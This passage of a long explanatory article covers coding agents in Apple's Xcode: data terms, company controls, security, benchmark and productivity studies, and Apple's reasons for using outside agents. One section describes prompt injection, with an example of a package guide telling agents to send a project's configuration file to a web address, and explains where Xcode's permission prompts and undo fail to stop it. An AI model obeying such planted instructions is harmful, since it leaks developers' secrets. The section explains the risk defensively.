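| A model on the developer's own Mac | No outside provider's | The request stays on the Mac |

The strictest data terms apply when someone uses ChatGPT in chat without an account. OpenAI receives some details with each request, such as the time zone, country and device type, but Xcode hides the Mac's IP address. If the user signs in, OpenAI's normal policy applies instead. Apple noted in 2025 that ChatGPT accounts allowed training by default and that users could turn this setting off.

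Apple states that none of its limits for ChatGPT apply to Codex, even though both products come from OpenAI. A developer who read the privacy terms for the chat in 2025 and started using Codex in 2026 would have to check the terms again.

Apple's promise that Swift Assist would not store code or train on it would have covered every user. ChatGPT without an account comes closest to that promise, although there is an exception for legal requirements. Apple makes no equivalent promise for agents. Its engineers told developers to read the provider's terms and choose their training settings in the provider's account.

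Turning off training doesn't necessarily reduce how much code an agent sends. Arize's *Is your coding agent uploading all your code?* reports that a security researcher recorded the traffic of Grok Build, SpaceXAI's coding agent. Grok Build was uploading entire Git repositories, including their full history, even when the "Improve the model" setting was off. SpaceXAI then released a fix.

The Grok Build case matters here because developers can add other agents to Xcode themselves. Xcode does not install Grok Build itself, and the case doesn't show what Claude Agent or Codex sends. A full Git history is also more sensitive than the current files because it still contains any secret key that a developer committed and later deleted.

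### Company Macs

An employer that doesn't want to leave these choices to each developer can turn off Xcode's coding assistant through mobile device management (MDM), which lets an administrator apply settings to many Macs at once. The administrator sets `CodingAssistantAllowExternalIntegrations` to `false`. The setting is for Xcode, so a company that wants to ban coding agents altogether would have to deal separately with those that run in a terminal.

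Companies also have less drastic options. Xcode accepts ChatGPT enterprise accounts, for companies that have negotiated their own terms with OpenAI. For companies worried about sending any private information to the cloud, Apple suggested in 2025 putting their own server between Xcode and the model. The server can inspect each request, block anything that must not leave the company and pass on the rest.

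Apple suggested this for chat models, but it was harder to do with agents. In March 2026, a developer wrote on Apple's forum that their company used models through Microsoft's cloud. Xcode could connect to these models for chat, but the built-in agents seemed to require an Anthropic or OpenAI account or key. Another developer, on a network without internet access, copied Claude Agent's files from a different Mac, but Xcode did not recognize them.

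Xcode 26.6 added support for ACP, which also lets companies add an agent with their own configuration. Apple's engineers gave this as one reason they were excited about the protocol.

### Hostile instructions and security flaws

A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as text in the same context. This makes agents vulnerable to prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in a file or web page that an agent is likely to read. For example, a package's setup guide might tell AI agents to send the project's configuration file to some web address. A person would probably find this odd and ignore it, but a model may treat it as part of its task.

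Xcode's controls address different parts of such an attack. If sending the file requires a command that isn't allowed, the developer gets a prompt and can notice the strange address, but a developer who has given standing permission for that command sees no prompt. Restricting the agent to certain files protects the rest of the Mac, but the agent can still read the configuration file because it is part of the project. Undo can repair the project afterward, but by then the agent has already sent the secret.

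An attacker could also try to get the agent to write harmful code into the app and run it as a test, which needs no separate terminal command. This is why the engineer in *Agentic Coding and Privacy* advised developers to make sure they trust the sources an agent reads. A stranger's instructions deserve as much care as a stranger's code, particularly when the agent has broad permissions.

Apple has also fixed ordinary security flaws in Xcode since the agents arrived. *About the security content of Xcode 26.4* (2026) describes a simulator flaw that could let an app read any file on the Mac as root, the account that normal file permissions don't restrict. Apple released the fix on 24 March, about four weeks after the final version of Xcode 26.3. The company did not connect the flaw with coding agents or report that anyone had used it in an attack.

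Such a flaw is even more worrying when an agent writes the app, because the developer may run it before reading the code. Several people in the *Xcode 26.4* thread recommended staying on Xcode 26.3 or going back to it because of new bugs in the agents, but anyone who did so probably kept the simulator flaw.

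## How well the agents work

Coding agents can finish many well-defined programming tasks without help, but their code is often not good enough to keep as it is, and studies disagree about whether they save developers time. Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how well agents work in Xcode, so the evidence comes from developers' accounts of their first weeks with Xcode 26.3 and from studies of the same or similar agents in other programs.

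### Finishing a task, writing good code and saving time

People who praise an agent often confuse three claims: that it produced something, that it finished the task, and that agents can finish such tasks in general. Suppose Anna asks for star ratings in her film app, and the stars appear twenty minutes later. The agent has finished the task if the ratings work. Showing that agents can do this in general requires giving them many tasks, counting the failures too, and checking the results with tests the agents didn't write.

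An agent's code is good if another developer can understand it and change it later without breaking something. To check this, someone who knows the app has to read the code, or someone has to count the bugs that turn up over the following months.

If Anna spends 10 minutes writing the request, 30 reading the result and 20 repairing it, the agent has saved her time only if the feature would have taken her more than an hour by hand. The agent's own 20 minutes of work count only if she sits and waits. Once Anna has built the feature with the agent, she can't measure how long it would have taken her to build it for the first time without one, so researchers need comparable tasks that developers do without an agent.

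An agent in Xcode can build the app, run tests and look at previews. These checks are mostly evidence for the first claim, and only partial evidence even there:

| Check | What a pass shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Build | The compiler accepts the code | A rating saved under the wrong film, or a missing entitlement |
| Test | The code gives the expected result in the tested cases | Other cases, or a mistake the agent also made in the test |
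| Preview | Part of the interface looks right with the data supplied | Very long titles, slow scrolling, ratings that vanish after a restart |

In the Landmarks demonstration, for example, a successful build did not show whether the weather would appear.

### The first users of Xcode 26.3

The most impressive account that Tsai collected is Troughton-Smith's. He gave an agent the code of SameGame, an old iOS puzzle game written in Objective-C, the language most Apple developers used before Swift. He added a file describing his coding style and asked for a complete one-to-one conversion to Swift. The agent turned 5,400 lines of Objective-C into 2,900 lines of Swift without further prompts. Troughton-Smith only had to update a few old project settings himself.

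This is good evidence that an agent can finish a large task, although he did not describe how he tested the game afterward. The shorter code is weak evidence of quality. A Swift version tends to be shorter whoever writes it, because Objective-C usually splits each part of a program across two files and repeats the declarations. The result was also in Swift 5, so it presumably didn't have to pass the checks for data races that came with Swift 6.

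Converting a program suits an agent well because the old version already specifies what the new one should do. In an earlier post, Troughton-Smith had refused to let Codex work on his existing apps.

Rambo liked many things about the agents but was frustrated when they forgot Xcode's own tools. Paul Haddad, another developer for Apple's platforms, tried an agent on a test project and admitted it was "pretty good". His main worry was about reading the code. He started reading line by line, but after a few minutes he found it hard not to skim. Jordan Morgan, who already used agents in the terminal, found them pleasant to use in Xcode and recommended Xcode as a starting point for people new to agents.

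All four are experienced developers who chose their own tasks and wrote within about a week of the announcement. None timed the same kind of work without an agent. Their accounts show that such results are possible, but not how common they are.

### Measurements on iOS and Android apps

The nearest thing to a measurement is *SWE-Bench Mobile* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which used 50 features that engineers at Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social network with more than 300 million monthly users, had built for its iPhone app. The study gave agents the written requirements, usually a design as well, and about 500,000 lines of Swift and Objective-C. It tested 22 combinations of a model and an agent (Cursor, Codex, Claude Code or the open-source OpenCode), all outside Xcode.

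The best combinations completed 12% of the tasks, or six out of 50. The success rate was 18% on tasks that required changes to one or two files and 2% on those that required changes to seven or more.

I would not read the 12% as the share of features that would have worked.

The tests search the text of the agent's changes for signs of the required edits, but never build or run the app. In one task, the agent had to raise the limit on saved emoji from 300 to 999 and let the company's server set it in future. One check required the old limit to be gone or raised to at least 450. Checks like this can accept code that doesn't compile and reject working code that solves the problem differently.

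The most common failure, at 54%, was a missing feature flag, a switch that lets a company turn on a new feature for some users first. A feature without one may work perfectly, but Xiaohongshu couldn't release it in its usual way.

Tian and colleagues emphasize that the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, completed 12% of the tasks (six) in Cursor but only 2% (one) in OpenCode. With so few tasks, six successes are compatible with a true success rate of about 6% to 24%. The program around the model probably matters, but the sixfold difference is a very rough estimate.

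Newer models have also overtaken those in the study, which included GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. SWE-bench Verified is a widely used set of 500 tasks from Python projects, most of them bug fixes. Vals AI, which tests models, reports that Claude Opus 5 solved 97% of the tasks that would take a person 15 minutes to an hour, and 90% of those that would take one to four hours. The 12% is therefore probably too low for current agents, but Python bug fixes are too different from new iPhone features to show by how much.

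Google's *Leaderboard Archive* (2026) gives November 2026 results for current models working as agents on 30 long Android app tasks, such as adding picture-in-picture video to a news app. Each agent tried every task five times, and Google used emulated Android devices rather than relying on reading the code alone. Claude Sonnet 5.5, running in Claude Code, came first with 40% (plausible range 24% to 56%), and GPT-6.1 Sol in Codex scored 29%.

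Many of the failed attempts came close. Google also estimates how near each attempt was to a complete solution, and Sonnet 5.5 averaged 81%. On one task in a file manager, it averaged 95% but failed all five attempts. A developer might finish such work quickly or might spend an afternoon finding what is missing.

Sonnet 5.5, which had the best result, cost about $52 per task, compared with about $3.30 for GPT-6.1 Sol (the cost of a full run divided by 30). Sonnet 5.5 also averaged well over two hours per task.

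### UIKit versus SwiftUI

In February 2026, Troughton-Smith thought Codex in Xcode was far better at creating great apps with UIKit or AppKit than with SwiftUI. In UIKit, Apple's older toolkit for iPhone interfaces, a developer writes code to create and change each element on the screen. SwiftUI makes those changes automatically, based on the developer's description of what the screen should contain.

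Troughton-Smith suspected that models had seen much more UIKit code, and that its more rigid structure helped. Rambo had also been frustrated with SwiftUI and was getting "very interesting results" with UIKit. He blamed SwiftUI's syntax, because models misplaced braces in complex code. They also put too much of the app's logic into the code for the screen. Jacob Bartlett, another developer Tsai quotes, asked whether people should move back to UIKit, since agents now write the tedious code that had been its main drawback.

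Some evidence supports the explanation from training data. *UICoder* (2024) reports that the creators of The Stack, a large collection of public code, accidentally left out Swift projects. A model trained mainly on that collection had seen little or no SwiftUI. The omission would have affected UIKit less, because developers also use it from Objective-C. But that was one older open model, so it is weak evidence about what OpenAI and Anthropic train on.

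Models in 2025 had trouble with Swift more generally. Verwer wrote in June 2025 that they handled Swift less well than other languages, especially its newer rules for running code in parallel. A month earlier, *SwiftEval* (Petrukha, Kurliak and Stulova, 2025) tested 44 models on 28 problems written by hand for Swift. Scores dropped significantly on problems that required Swift-specific features, most of all for small models.

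The explanation based on braces looks weaker for later models. In Cocoa with Love's *LLMs twelve months later*, a Swift developer gave several models a single prompt, without an agent, to write a SwiftUI Mac app that imitates the sound of rain. GPT-4o's attempt had 21 errors in 383 lines and lacked most of the functions. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 all produced apps that worked after one or two small corrections. Claude's app was the best and needed only one added line, to import Combine. An agent that can build the app would normally find and fix such an error itself.

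Even the best app used older techniques, such as `ObservableObject` where Apple's newer `Observable` would have been better. Older code still builds without errors, so an agent won't find this problem by building the app. One developer ran this test on one app and noticed that changing a few words of the prompt could turn a working result into a broken one.

By June 2026, researchers had used Claude Code to build 26 SwiftUI apps for *iOSWorld* (2026), a benchmark of agents that operate phones. Human developers checked the apps. The work shows that Claude Code could build usable SwiftUI apps with human review, but not how much the developers had to correct.

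Android offers a partial comparison because it also has an older and a newer way to write interfaces. Six of Google's 30 tasks require an agent to convert screens from the older system, XML views, to the newer one, Compose. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 13% of its attempts at these tasks (4 of 30) and 47% of its attempts at the other 24 tasks (56 of 120). However, converting screens in a large existing app is hard for reasons unrelated to Compose, and Google has no tasks that convert Compose to XML views.

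Settling the question would require a test in which current models build the same apps in both toolkits. Troughton-Smith may well have been right about the model Xcode had at the time. But the models have improved a lot, and agents can now check SwiftUI code against current documentation and previews, so his impression is a poor reason to move an app back to UIKit in December 2026.

### Whether the code is good enough to keep

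METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, had open-source maintainers, who decide which changes go into a project, review agents' solutions to SWE-bench Verified tasks. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the solutions that passed the tests, even after an adjustment for inconsistent decisions.

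The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, and they had no chance to respond to criticism as a human programmer would. A developer using Xcode can ask for a second version, so the result is best read as an estimate for first drafts.

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes how some tests in the original SWE-bench were so specific that they could reject correct fixes. Such tests understate agents' ability, while counting the solutions that METR's maintainers rejected overstates it.

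Later models still have trouble with quality. Snorkel AI (2026) runs Senior SWE-Bench, a benchmark that counts "tasteful" solutions and uses a panel of language models as judges. In July 2026, Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol tied for first place, each scoring 34.7% on a single try. Opus 5 solved nearly all of SWE-bench Verified, but the tasks there are different, so taste explains only part of the gap.

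The best available measure of how well agents work on real iOS projects is how often maintainers accept their pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. *On the Adoption of AI Coding Agents in Open-source Android and iOS* (2026) found that maintainers accepted 63.7% of agents' pull requests in iOS projects and 71.0% in Android projects. On iOS, the differences between agents were not statistically significant. Acceptance is an imperfect measure of quality because a person may have corrected the code first, and a developer who works alone may be approving their own agent's changes.

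Amplifying's *Swift Coding Agents* counted 168,000 pull requests with an agent's mark in public Swift projects during its October 2026 window, or 42.6% of all pull requests in those projects. Claude Code accounted for 79% of the marked pull requests.

### Whether developers save time

The best-known experiment found that developers took 19% longer to do tasks when they could use AI. In the first half of 2025, METR had 16 experienced open-source developers do 246 tasks in projects they knew well, randomly choosing the tasks for which they could use AI. According to *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026), the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterward they believed it had cut it by 20%.

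The experiment ended the month Apple announced Xcode 26, well before Xcode could run agents. METR began a second one in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that AI reduced the time tasks took by 18% for the ten developers who had also taken part in the first experiment (plausible range 38% less to 9% more) and by 4% for the 47 new ones (15% less to 9% more). Both ranges include zero, so AI may have made no difference for either group.

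METR considers the new data unreliable, mainly because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed held back some tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 without it. The experiment therefore missed many of the cases where AI helps most. Some developers also worked on something else while an agent was busy, which made it hard to record how long a task took. METR thinks developers probably were faster with AI by early 2026, but that its data are very weak evidence of how much faster.

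METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used a language model to read 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven METR employees and estimate how long the work would have taken a person without AI. The estimates ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times as long as the work took with AI. The true gain is probably much lower, perhaps partly because people give agents work they would never have done by hand. METR treats the figures as a soft upper limit.

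A study at Microsoft more closely resembles a move from Xcode's chat assistant to an agent, because the company's engineers already had AI in their code editors when it offered them two command-line agents, Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI, in early 2026. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) used records from tens of thousands of engineers in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*. They estimate that engineers who adopted an agent completed about 24% more pull requests than they otherwise would have. The gain lasted through the four months of the study.

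The engineers chose whether to use an agent, so the estimate depends on how well the researchers allowed for other differences between the groups. Pull requests also vary in size, and Murphy-Hill and colleagues point out that the number completed is not the same as the value delivered.

Some of the time one developer saves can become work for colleagues. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a research review, describes data that the company Faros AI collected from 22,000 developers. Individual gains persisted into May 2026, but code review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request all grew several times faster.

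How well agents work also depends on the user's experience with them. In *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026), engineers at a company tried an agent on realistic tasks over two dedicated days. With the agent, they did not complete more tasks, work faster or produce software that functioned better. The researchers considered inexperience with agents a major cause, and the gap in code quality between work with and without AI had narrowed by the second day.

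Developers who know how to use agents probably save time with them in 2026, at least on suitable tasks. How much they save is uncertain, and none of these studies was specific to Apple developers.

### Trusting an agent too much

METR's first experiment is also relevant to Haddad's worry about skimming. The developers' estimates missed the measured result by 39 percentage points, even though they had just finished the tasks. People who misjudge their own working time that badly may also misjudge how carefully they have read an agent's code.

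At ten lines a minute, Troughton-Smith would need almost five hours to read the 2,900 lines of Swift carefully. The more code an agent writes at once, the more tempting it is to rely on a successful build instead.

Apple's engineers said in June 2026 that they had become very experienced in benchmarking agents and models, but they gave no figures. They told developers that the deciding factor in choosing a model is "the vibes". Vibes are a reasonable guide to which tool someone will enjoy using, but the METR result shows that they are a bad way to judge speed.

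Their other suggestions were more useful. Developers can start with tasks they already know how to do and compare the agent's solution with their own. They can also keep a scorecard of mistakes that matter in their project and test each new model against it. For Anna's film app, the scorecard might include losing a rating after a restart and putting calculations in the code for the screen.

### Failed requests and delayed models

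Some early users couldn't get an answer from an agent. In the Apple forum thread *Xcode 26.3 RC*, a developer signed in to Claude Agent, typed "HI" and got the message "Your request couldn't be completed." The same subscription worked in the terminal, so neither the account nor its usage limit caused the problem. Another developer had similar trouble when signing in with a free account, but got the agent to work with an API key.

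Several people on Apple's forum reported that in Xcode 26.4, Claude Agent stopped working after some hours or about a day because its sign-in had expired. Xcode still showed them as signed in, but they had to sign out and back in. One developer had the problem on two computers and had not seen it in Xcode 26.3. In April, another developer could no longer use Codex, apparently since updating to Xcode 26.4.1, although ChatGPT still worked in the chat.

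These support forum posts show that an agent could fail in Xcode while the same company's service worked elsewhere. We can't tell from them how common the faults were, because people post there when something has gone wrong. Some outside agents had a separate problem with MCP replies that were missing fields.

Developers using Codex in Xcode also had to wait for a newer model. On 19 February 2026, more than two weeks after the first release candidate, Tsai recorded Troughton-Smith's complaint that Xcode's version was stuck on gpt-5.2-codex. The second candidate came out the next day with a version of Codex that could use gpt-5.3-codex. Troughton-Smith guessed that Apple had held back the final release for this reason.

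Apple can also update an agent without releasing a new Xcode, which should shorten such delays. One developer on Apple's forum updated Claude Agent from version 2.1.59 to 2.1.81 this way. After the developer installed Xcode 26.4.1, Xcode again listed 2.1.59 as the newest version.

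## Why Apple used outside agents

In Xcode 26, other companies supplied the language models, while Apple wrote the loop that searched the project for missing code. In Xcode 26.3, Anthropic and OpenAI supplied the loop too, leaving Apple to provide the tools, documentation and guidance that their agents use.

| Part | Xcode 26 assistant | Agents installed in Xcode 26.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | OpenAI, Anthropic or another provider | Anthropic or OpenAI |
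| Loop around the model | Apple | Anthropic or OpenAI |
| Main instructions | Apple | Anthropic or OpenAI, with additions from Apple |
| Tools for Xcode projects | Apple | Apple |
| Window the developer types in | Apple | Apple |

Apple had already written a small loop for the assistant, so a good explanation has to cover why it didn't extend that loop into its own agent. Three other facts also need explaining: Apple offered several companies' models instead of one, announced the agents in February, and left developers to pay the providers. An explanation can be right about one of these facts and irrelevant to the rest.

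### Apple's stated reasons

When Apple announced Xcode 26.3, Susan Prescott, its vice president of Worldwide Developer Relations, said the goal was to "put industry-leading technologies directly in developers' hands". Apple also promised developers "the flexibility to work with the model that best fits their project". Four months later, Apple called the agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in Xcode 27 "today's best models and agents".

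These are reasons to offer a choice of good models. They don't explain why none of the models is Apple's own, since they would apply equally if one were.

In the June 2026 question session, a developer asked whether Foundation Models, Apple's own language models, which other apps can use, could be the agent in Xcode. The developer didn't want to give Anthropic, OpenAI or Google access for privacy reasons. One Apple engineer answered that the panel had already covered this when it discussed local models, and recommended a talk on running agents with MLX, Apple's software for running models on a Mac. Another said that an array of Mac Studios could run one of the largest models.

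Apple's written summary of this answer begins with "Yes", but it describes running a model locally with MLX, which was not quite the question. The panelists may have taken "foundation model" in its general sense of any large, versatile model. Nobody said that Apple's own models were too weak for the job or that Apple planned an agent based on them. The panel had a rule against discussing future plans.

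Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, said in May 2025 that Apple wanted to have "certain models" of its own and would use partners for others. He was discussing Apple's AI strategy in general and did not say whether its coding models would be its own or a partner's. The explanations below are therefore inferences, some made by journalists and developers and some drawn from how Xcode works.

### No competitive coding model

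The simplest explanation is that Apple had nothing good enough to offer. It depends on three premises:

1. An agent that works for a long time without supervision needs a very capable model.
2. Apple had no such model for programming when it designed Xcode 26 and Xcode 26.3.
3. Apple could not build one in time, or license one and run it itself on terms it would accept.

It's fairly clear that the long runs Apple advertises need a capable model. Apple's engineers warned that small models need strict tests to stay on course. But they also said a bigger model doesn't always give better results, so developers can give some work to a smaller one.

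The best evidence that Apple lacked a strong coding model is a May 2025 Bloomberg report, reprinted in Deccan Chronicle as *Apple, Anthropic Team Up To Build AI Coding Platform*. According to the report, Apple's engineers had complained internally that the company's own system could make things up and even slow down app development. These problems may explain why Apple never released Swift Assist, but the account comes from unnamed sources and Apple declined to comment.

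Apple also started late. According to the same report, GitHub Copilot's code completion helped convince Apple's executives around the end of 2022 that they were behind in generative AI. By the time Apple announced Swift Assist, other companies had been selling AI coding tools for years.

Licensing a model was possible but expensive. Bloomberg's Mark Gurman, quoted by MacTrast, said that in talks about Siri, Anthropic had wanted several billion dollars a year, with the price doubling each year for three years. If "several" meant three, the three years would have cost $21 billion (3 + 6 + 12). Apple chose Google instead, and Bloomberg's *Apple, Google Confirm Multiyear Deal for AI Technology, Siri* (2026) put the planned price at about $1 billion a year. Siri has far more users than Xcode, so a license for Xcode alone would presumably have cost much less.

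Even if all three premises are true, they explain only why Apple used outside *models*. Apple could have run its own agent loop around Claude, as Cursor does with models from several companies, so there must be another reason it used an outside loop too.

Apple likely chose outside agents partly for their quality. Anthropic and OpenAI develop their agents alongside their models, and the program around a model probably makes a large difference to how well the agent works, as the gap between Cursor and OpenCode with the same Claude model suggested. Apple may also have wanted agents that developers already knew. In the June session, an engineer said that Apple had worked hard to let people use techniques in Xcode 27 that they had learned with agents elsewhere, which is easier if Xcode offers the agent they already use.

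### Apple's research on interface code

Apple's researchers have trained models to write interface code, and their results help show how far the company was from having its own coding model. *UICoder*, by researchers at Apple and Carnegie Mellon University, started from StarChat-Beta, an open model with 15 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). StarChat-Beta's training data contained almost no SwiftUI, and only 3% of the programs it wrote for the researchers' test compiled.

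The researchers improved it with its own output:

1. The model wrote 100,000 to 200,000 SwiftUI programs from descriptions of app screens.
2. A compiler rejected every program that contained an error.
3. A second model, which compares images with text, checked whether a picture of the resulting screen matched the description.
4. The researchers removed near-duplicates, trained the model on what remained, and began again.

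At first only 0.4% of the programs survived, or roughly 400 to 800 per round. After four rounds, 79% of the model's programs for a separate set of 200 descriptions compiled. The best version reached 82%, about two programs more than GPT-4 (81%) but fewer than GPT-3.5 (88%).

People still preferred the screens made by OpenAI's models. Six members of the research team made around 3,000 comparisons without knowing which model had produced which screen. The researchers used these choices to calculate Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. The highest-rated version of UICoder scored 1,099 and GPT-4 scored 1,189. Under the Elo formula, that 90-point gap means UICoder should win about 37% of its comparisons with GPT-4.

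This was impressive for a model that began at 3%, but the model was still far from being a coding agent. The programs in the test averaged 52 lines, and the researchers judged screenshots rather than the quality of the code. An agent is useful after a failed build mainly because it can correct errors, but the researchers noticed that rejecting every program with an error can teach a model to avoid errors by writing something simple instead.

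Training on SwiftUI code written by a stronger commercial model might have helped, but Apple's researchers pointed out that this would break the provider's terms of service.

*Improving User Interface Generation Models from Designer Feedback* (Wu, Swearngin and colleagues, 2025) is about the appearance of interfaces. The researchers used Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to produce about 6,400 web pages. Then 21 professional designers ranked pages, commented on them, sketched corrections or changed the designs directly. Their feedback provided about 1,500 examples from which models could learn what designers prefer.

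Sketches and direct changes helped considerably more than rankings. Human judges preferred the best resulting model to every other model in the comparison, including the much larger GPT-5. So by September 2025 Apple's researchers could make an open model better than a leading commercial one at a narrow task, designing web pages. But a model can be very good at that without being able to find a bug in a large Swift project.

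Both teams began with somebody else's model, but this is limited evidence that Apple had no strong coding model, because each team had other reasons for its choice. The *UICoder* team wanted a model without usage restrictions, and Wu and colleagues wanted one that fit on a single graphics processor. Researchers who plan to publish also often prefer open models, whatever their employer has in-house. Apple did have a small code model of its own, which completes code in Xcode.

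Apple's researchers also study agents. In early October 2026, Apple listed papers on training one agent in many environments, on models that learn from written feedback on their own failures, and on how much of a harness a strong agent needs. Apple therefore has people who understand the agent loop it took from other companies, but these papers don't show that it had a competitive agent to release in February.

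### Claude inside Apple

In May 2025, Bloomberg reported on a new version of Xcode for Apple's own engineers, which used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. Programmers typed requests into a chat window. The tool could write, edit and test code, try out an app's interface and help manage bug fixes. Deccan Chronicle said Apple was rolling the tool out slowly inside the company and had not decided whether to release it to the public.

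If the description was accurate, the internal tool could do things in May, such as testing, that the assistant announced in June could not. Agents in the public version of Xcode didn't get tools for operating an app's interface until Xcode 27. Apple may have thought the internal tool wasn't ready for outsiders, or the report may have described plans as finished features. Either way, Apple seems to have been working on something like an agent with Claude well before 2026.

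Bloomberg described the partnership as an acknowledgment that Apple could use outside help. It also reported that the Anthropic system and Apple's own might eventually work together, so Apple hadn't necessarily given up on its own model.

By early 2026, Apple and Anthropic seemed closer. After the Google deal became public, Gurman said in an interview that "Apple runs on Anthropic at this point", 9to5Mac reported. He said Anthropic powered much of Apple's product development and many of its internal tools, and that Apple had custom versions of Claude on its own servers.

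Tsai's *Claude at Apple* (2026) records that Apple shipped version 5.13 of its Apple Support app with `Claude.md` files inside. Such files give Claude's coding agent instructions about a project. Apple quickly released version 5.13.1 without them. The files strongly suggest that someone used Claude to develop the app, but one app can't confirm that the whole company "runs on" Claude.

Apple has unusually strong reasons to use its own model internally, because its code reveals unreleased products and an in-house model wouldn't require negotiating with a supplier. If its engineers chose Claude anyway, Apple's own models were probably much worse at programming. The reported use of Claude is stronger evidence than the research papers that Apple lacked a competitive model, although most of the reporting comes from one journalist's sources.

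### The models Apple built with Google

On 12 January 2026, three weeks before Apple announced Xcode 26.3, Google and Apple said in a joint statement that Apple would base its next language models on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology, as part of a multi-year collaboration (Google, 2026). The companies said Apple had evaluated the options and found Google's technology "the most capable foundation".

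The statement was about Apple Intelligence and Siri and did not mention Xcode. But it was a public admission that Apple preferred to build on another company's work in a field where it had earlier developed its own models.

In June, Apple presented the models it had developed with Google's help. According to MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026), Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, said that the amount of Google's assistant Apple uses "is none", so people who use Siri are not talking to the Gemini app.

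Two of the five models run on Apple's devices and three run on servers. One of the server models creates and edits images. Another, AFM 3 Cloud Pro, matters most for programming, and Apple recommends it for complex reasoning and "agentic tool use". It was too demanding for Apple's usual servers, which use Apple's own chips, so Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to NVIDIA processors in Google's cloud.

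A model in a coding agent has to use tools, but Apple's published evaluations included no coding results. They covered following instructions, truthfulness, presentation, images, speech and some categories such as math. Raters were about 10% more satisfied with Cloud Pro's text answers than with those of the next server model down, but that is weak evidence of how well it can repair a failed build. Apple may have left coding out because the models did poorly at it, or because it designed them for Siri and everyday apps.

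Apple introduced these models four months after Xcode 26.3, so they could not have powered the first agents in Xcode. Their arrival makes it less certain that Apple continued to rely on outside agents because it lacked a model. By June 2026, Apple had a server model intended for agents and a partner with an excellent coding model, but it added Google's Gemini agent to Xcode and still offered no agent of its own.

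### Xcode's tools as Apple's advantage

Perhaps Apple didn't need its own coding model. It makes its money mainly from devices and services, and it benefits from good apps whichever company's model helps to write them. Many companies can train a language model, but only Apple controls Xcode, the previews and the documentation for its new SDKs. If those tools work with any model, Apple can let the providers compete and give developers whichever model is best at the time.

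In June 2026, Apple's engineers cited Xcode's tools and Apple's knowledge of its platforms as advantages over outside agents, but did not claim to have a better model. Apple also noted that the documentation tool works with Claude, Codex, Gemini or a local model. Xcode downloads the documentation separately, including versions written for models, so Apple can give every agent information about a new feature without retraining any model.

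Apple's support for open standards fits this explanation well. Apple opened Xcode's tools to any agent that supports MCP, not just Claude Agent and Codex, a decision that Carmo called "unusually open for Apple" in a reaction that Tsai collected. Apple later opened the sidebar to any agent that supports ACP. Copilot has since joined the assistant too, although GitHub (2026) is keeping its separate extension for Xcode.

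Saagar Jha, another developer in Tsai's collection, complained that Apple had apparently been able to write documentation and add meaningful integrations all along, but had done it for AI models instead of for developers.

The main problem with this explanation is that in 2024 Apple wanted to provide the whole service itself, including the model, and turned to other companies only after Swift Assist failed to appear. Letting models compete may be a sensible strategy that Apple adopted because its original one hadn't worked. Apple would praise choice and openness either way, so its statements don't show whether choice was the reason for using outside agents or a consequence of it.

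The tools are also a less secure advantage than they seem, because developers can use them without spending much time in Xcode. *Claude Code brings live iOS app testing into its Mac app* (Mendes, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Mac app added a pane in July where people can test an iPhone app in an interactive simulator. The pane requires Xcode and its iOS components to be installed.

A developer in the June session had used Claude Code in the terminal for so long that they barely needed Xcode anymore, and asked what they were missing. The engineers said that Xcode shows code changes and previews beside the conversation, and tracks which files are open and what the developer has selected. That information makes a request such as "change this" easier to interpret. The engineers also conceded that the terminal is sometimes the right choice.

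Apple's SDKs and simulator give it a much stronger advantage than Xcode's interface for working with agents. Anthropic has built an interface of its own, but it can't easily replace the SDKs and simulator, which remain valuable even to developers who never look at Xcode.

### Developers moving to other tools

Apple may also have feared losing programmers to Cursor, Claude Code and Codex. By this argument, many Apple developers had begun to do their daily work in other programs, and Apple wanted them back, or at least didn't want more to leave. Adding the agents they already liked would have been the fastest way to respond, and waiting until June would have been too slow.

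The timing is the most direct evidence. Apple normally saves large new Xcode features for WWDC, but it announced these in February, four months before the conference. Gruber, whom Tsai quotes, found the features less interesting than the fact that "Apple saw the need to release this now". Tsai added that Apple hadn't even waited for the final version before sending out its press release. That version came out 23 days later, after Apple had released a beta of Xcode 26.4.

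Jason Anthony Guy, a writer in the same collection, presumed that Apple wanted to benefit from the excitement about tools such as Cursor and Copilot. OpenAI had also just released a Mac app for Codex, which Tsai posted about on 2 February, the day before Apple's announcement.

The Codex app can't have prompted Apple's work. Jordan Morgan pointed out that Apple hadn't waited for the app to ship before starting a new branch of Xcode, and that its careful configuration for Codex showed longer preparation. Apple's engineers said in June that they had started adding agents about six months earlier, which would be around December. If that rough date is right, Apple prepared the release in a couple of months. Developing a new agent that quickly would have been hard, but connecting two existing ones to Xcode is much more plausible.

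The unusual release schedule also has innocent explanations. Xcode Releases, which tracks versions, noted that Xcode 14.3, 15.3 and 16.3 also had two release candidates each. Apple had added Claude sign-in during the August beta of Xcode 26, not at WWDC, so it was already releasing AI features when they were ready. Because AI models change every few months, a company might release features this way even if none of its developers were leaving.

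There is also no good count of how many developers had left Xcode. Verwer, Ricouard and others had written that Cursor or Claude Code was better, but developers who write about their tools probably try new ones sooner than most. Amplifying's figure for Claude Code in public Swift projects is from October 2026, when people could also use Claude inside Xcode, so it doesn't show where developers worked in 2025.

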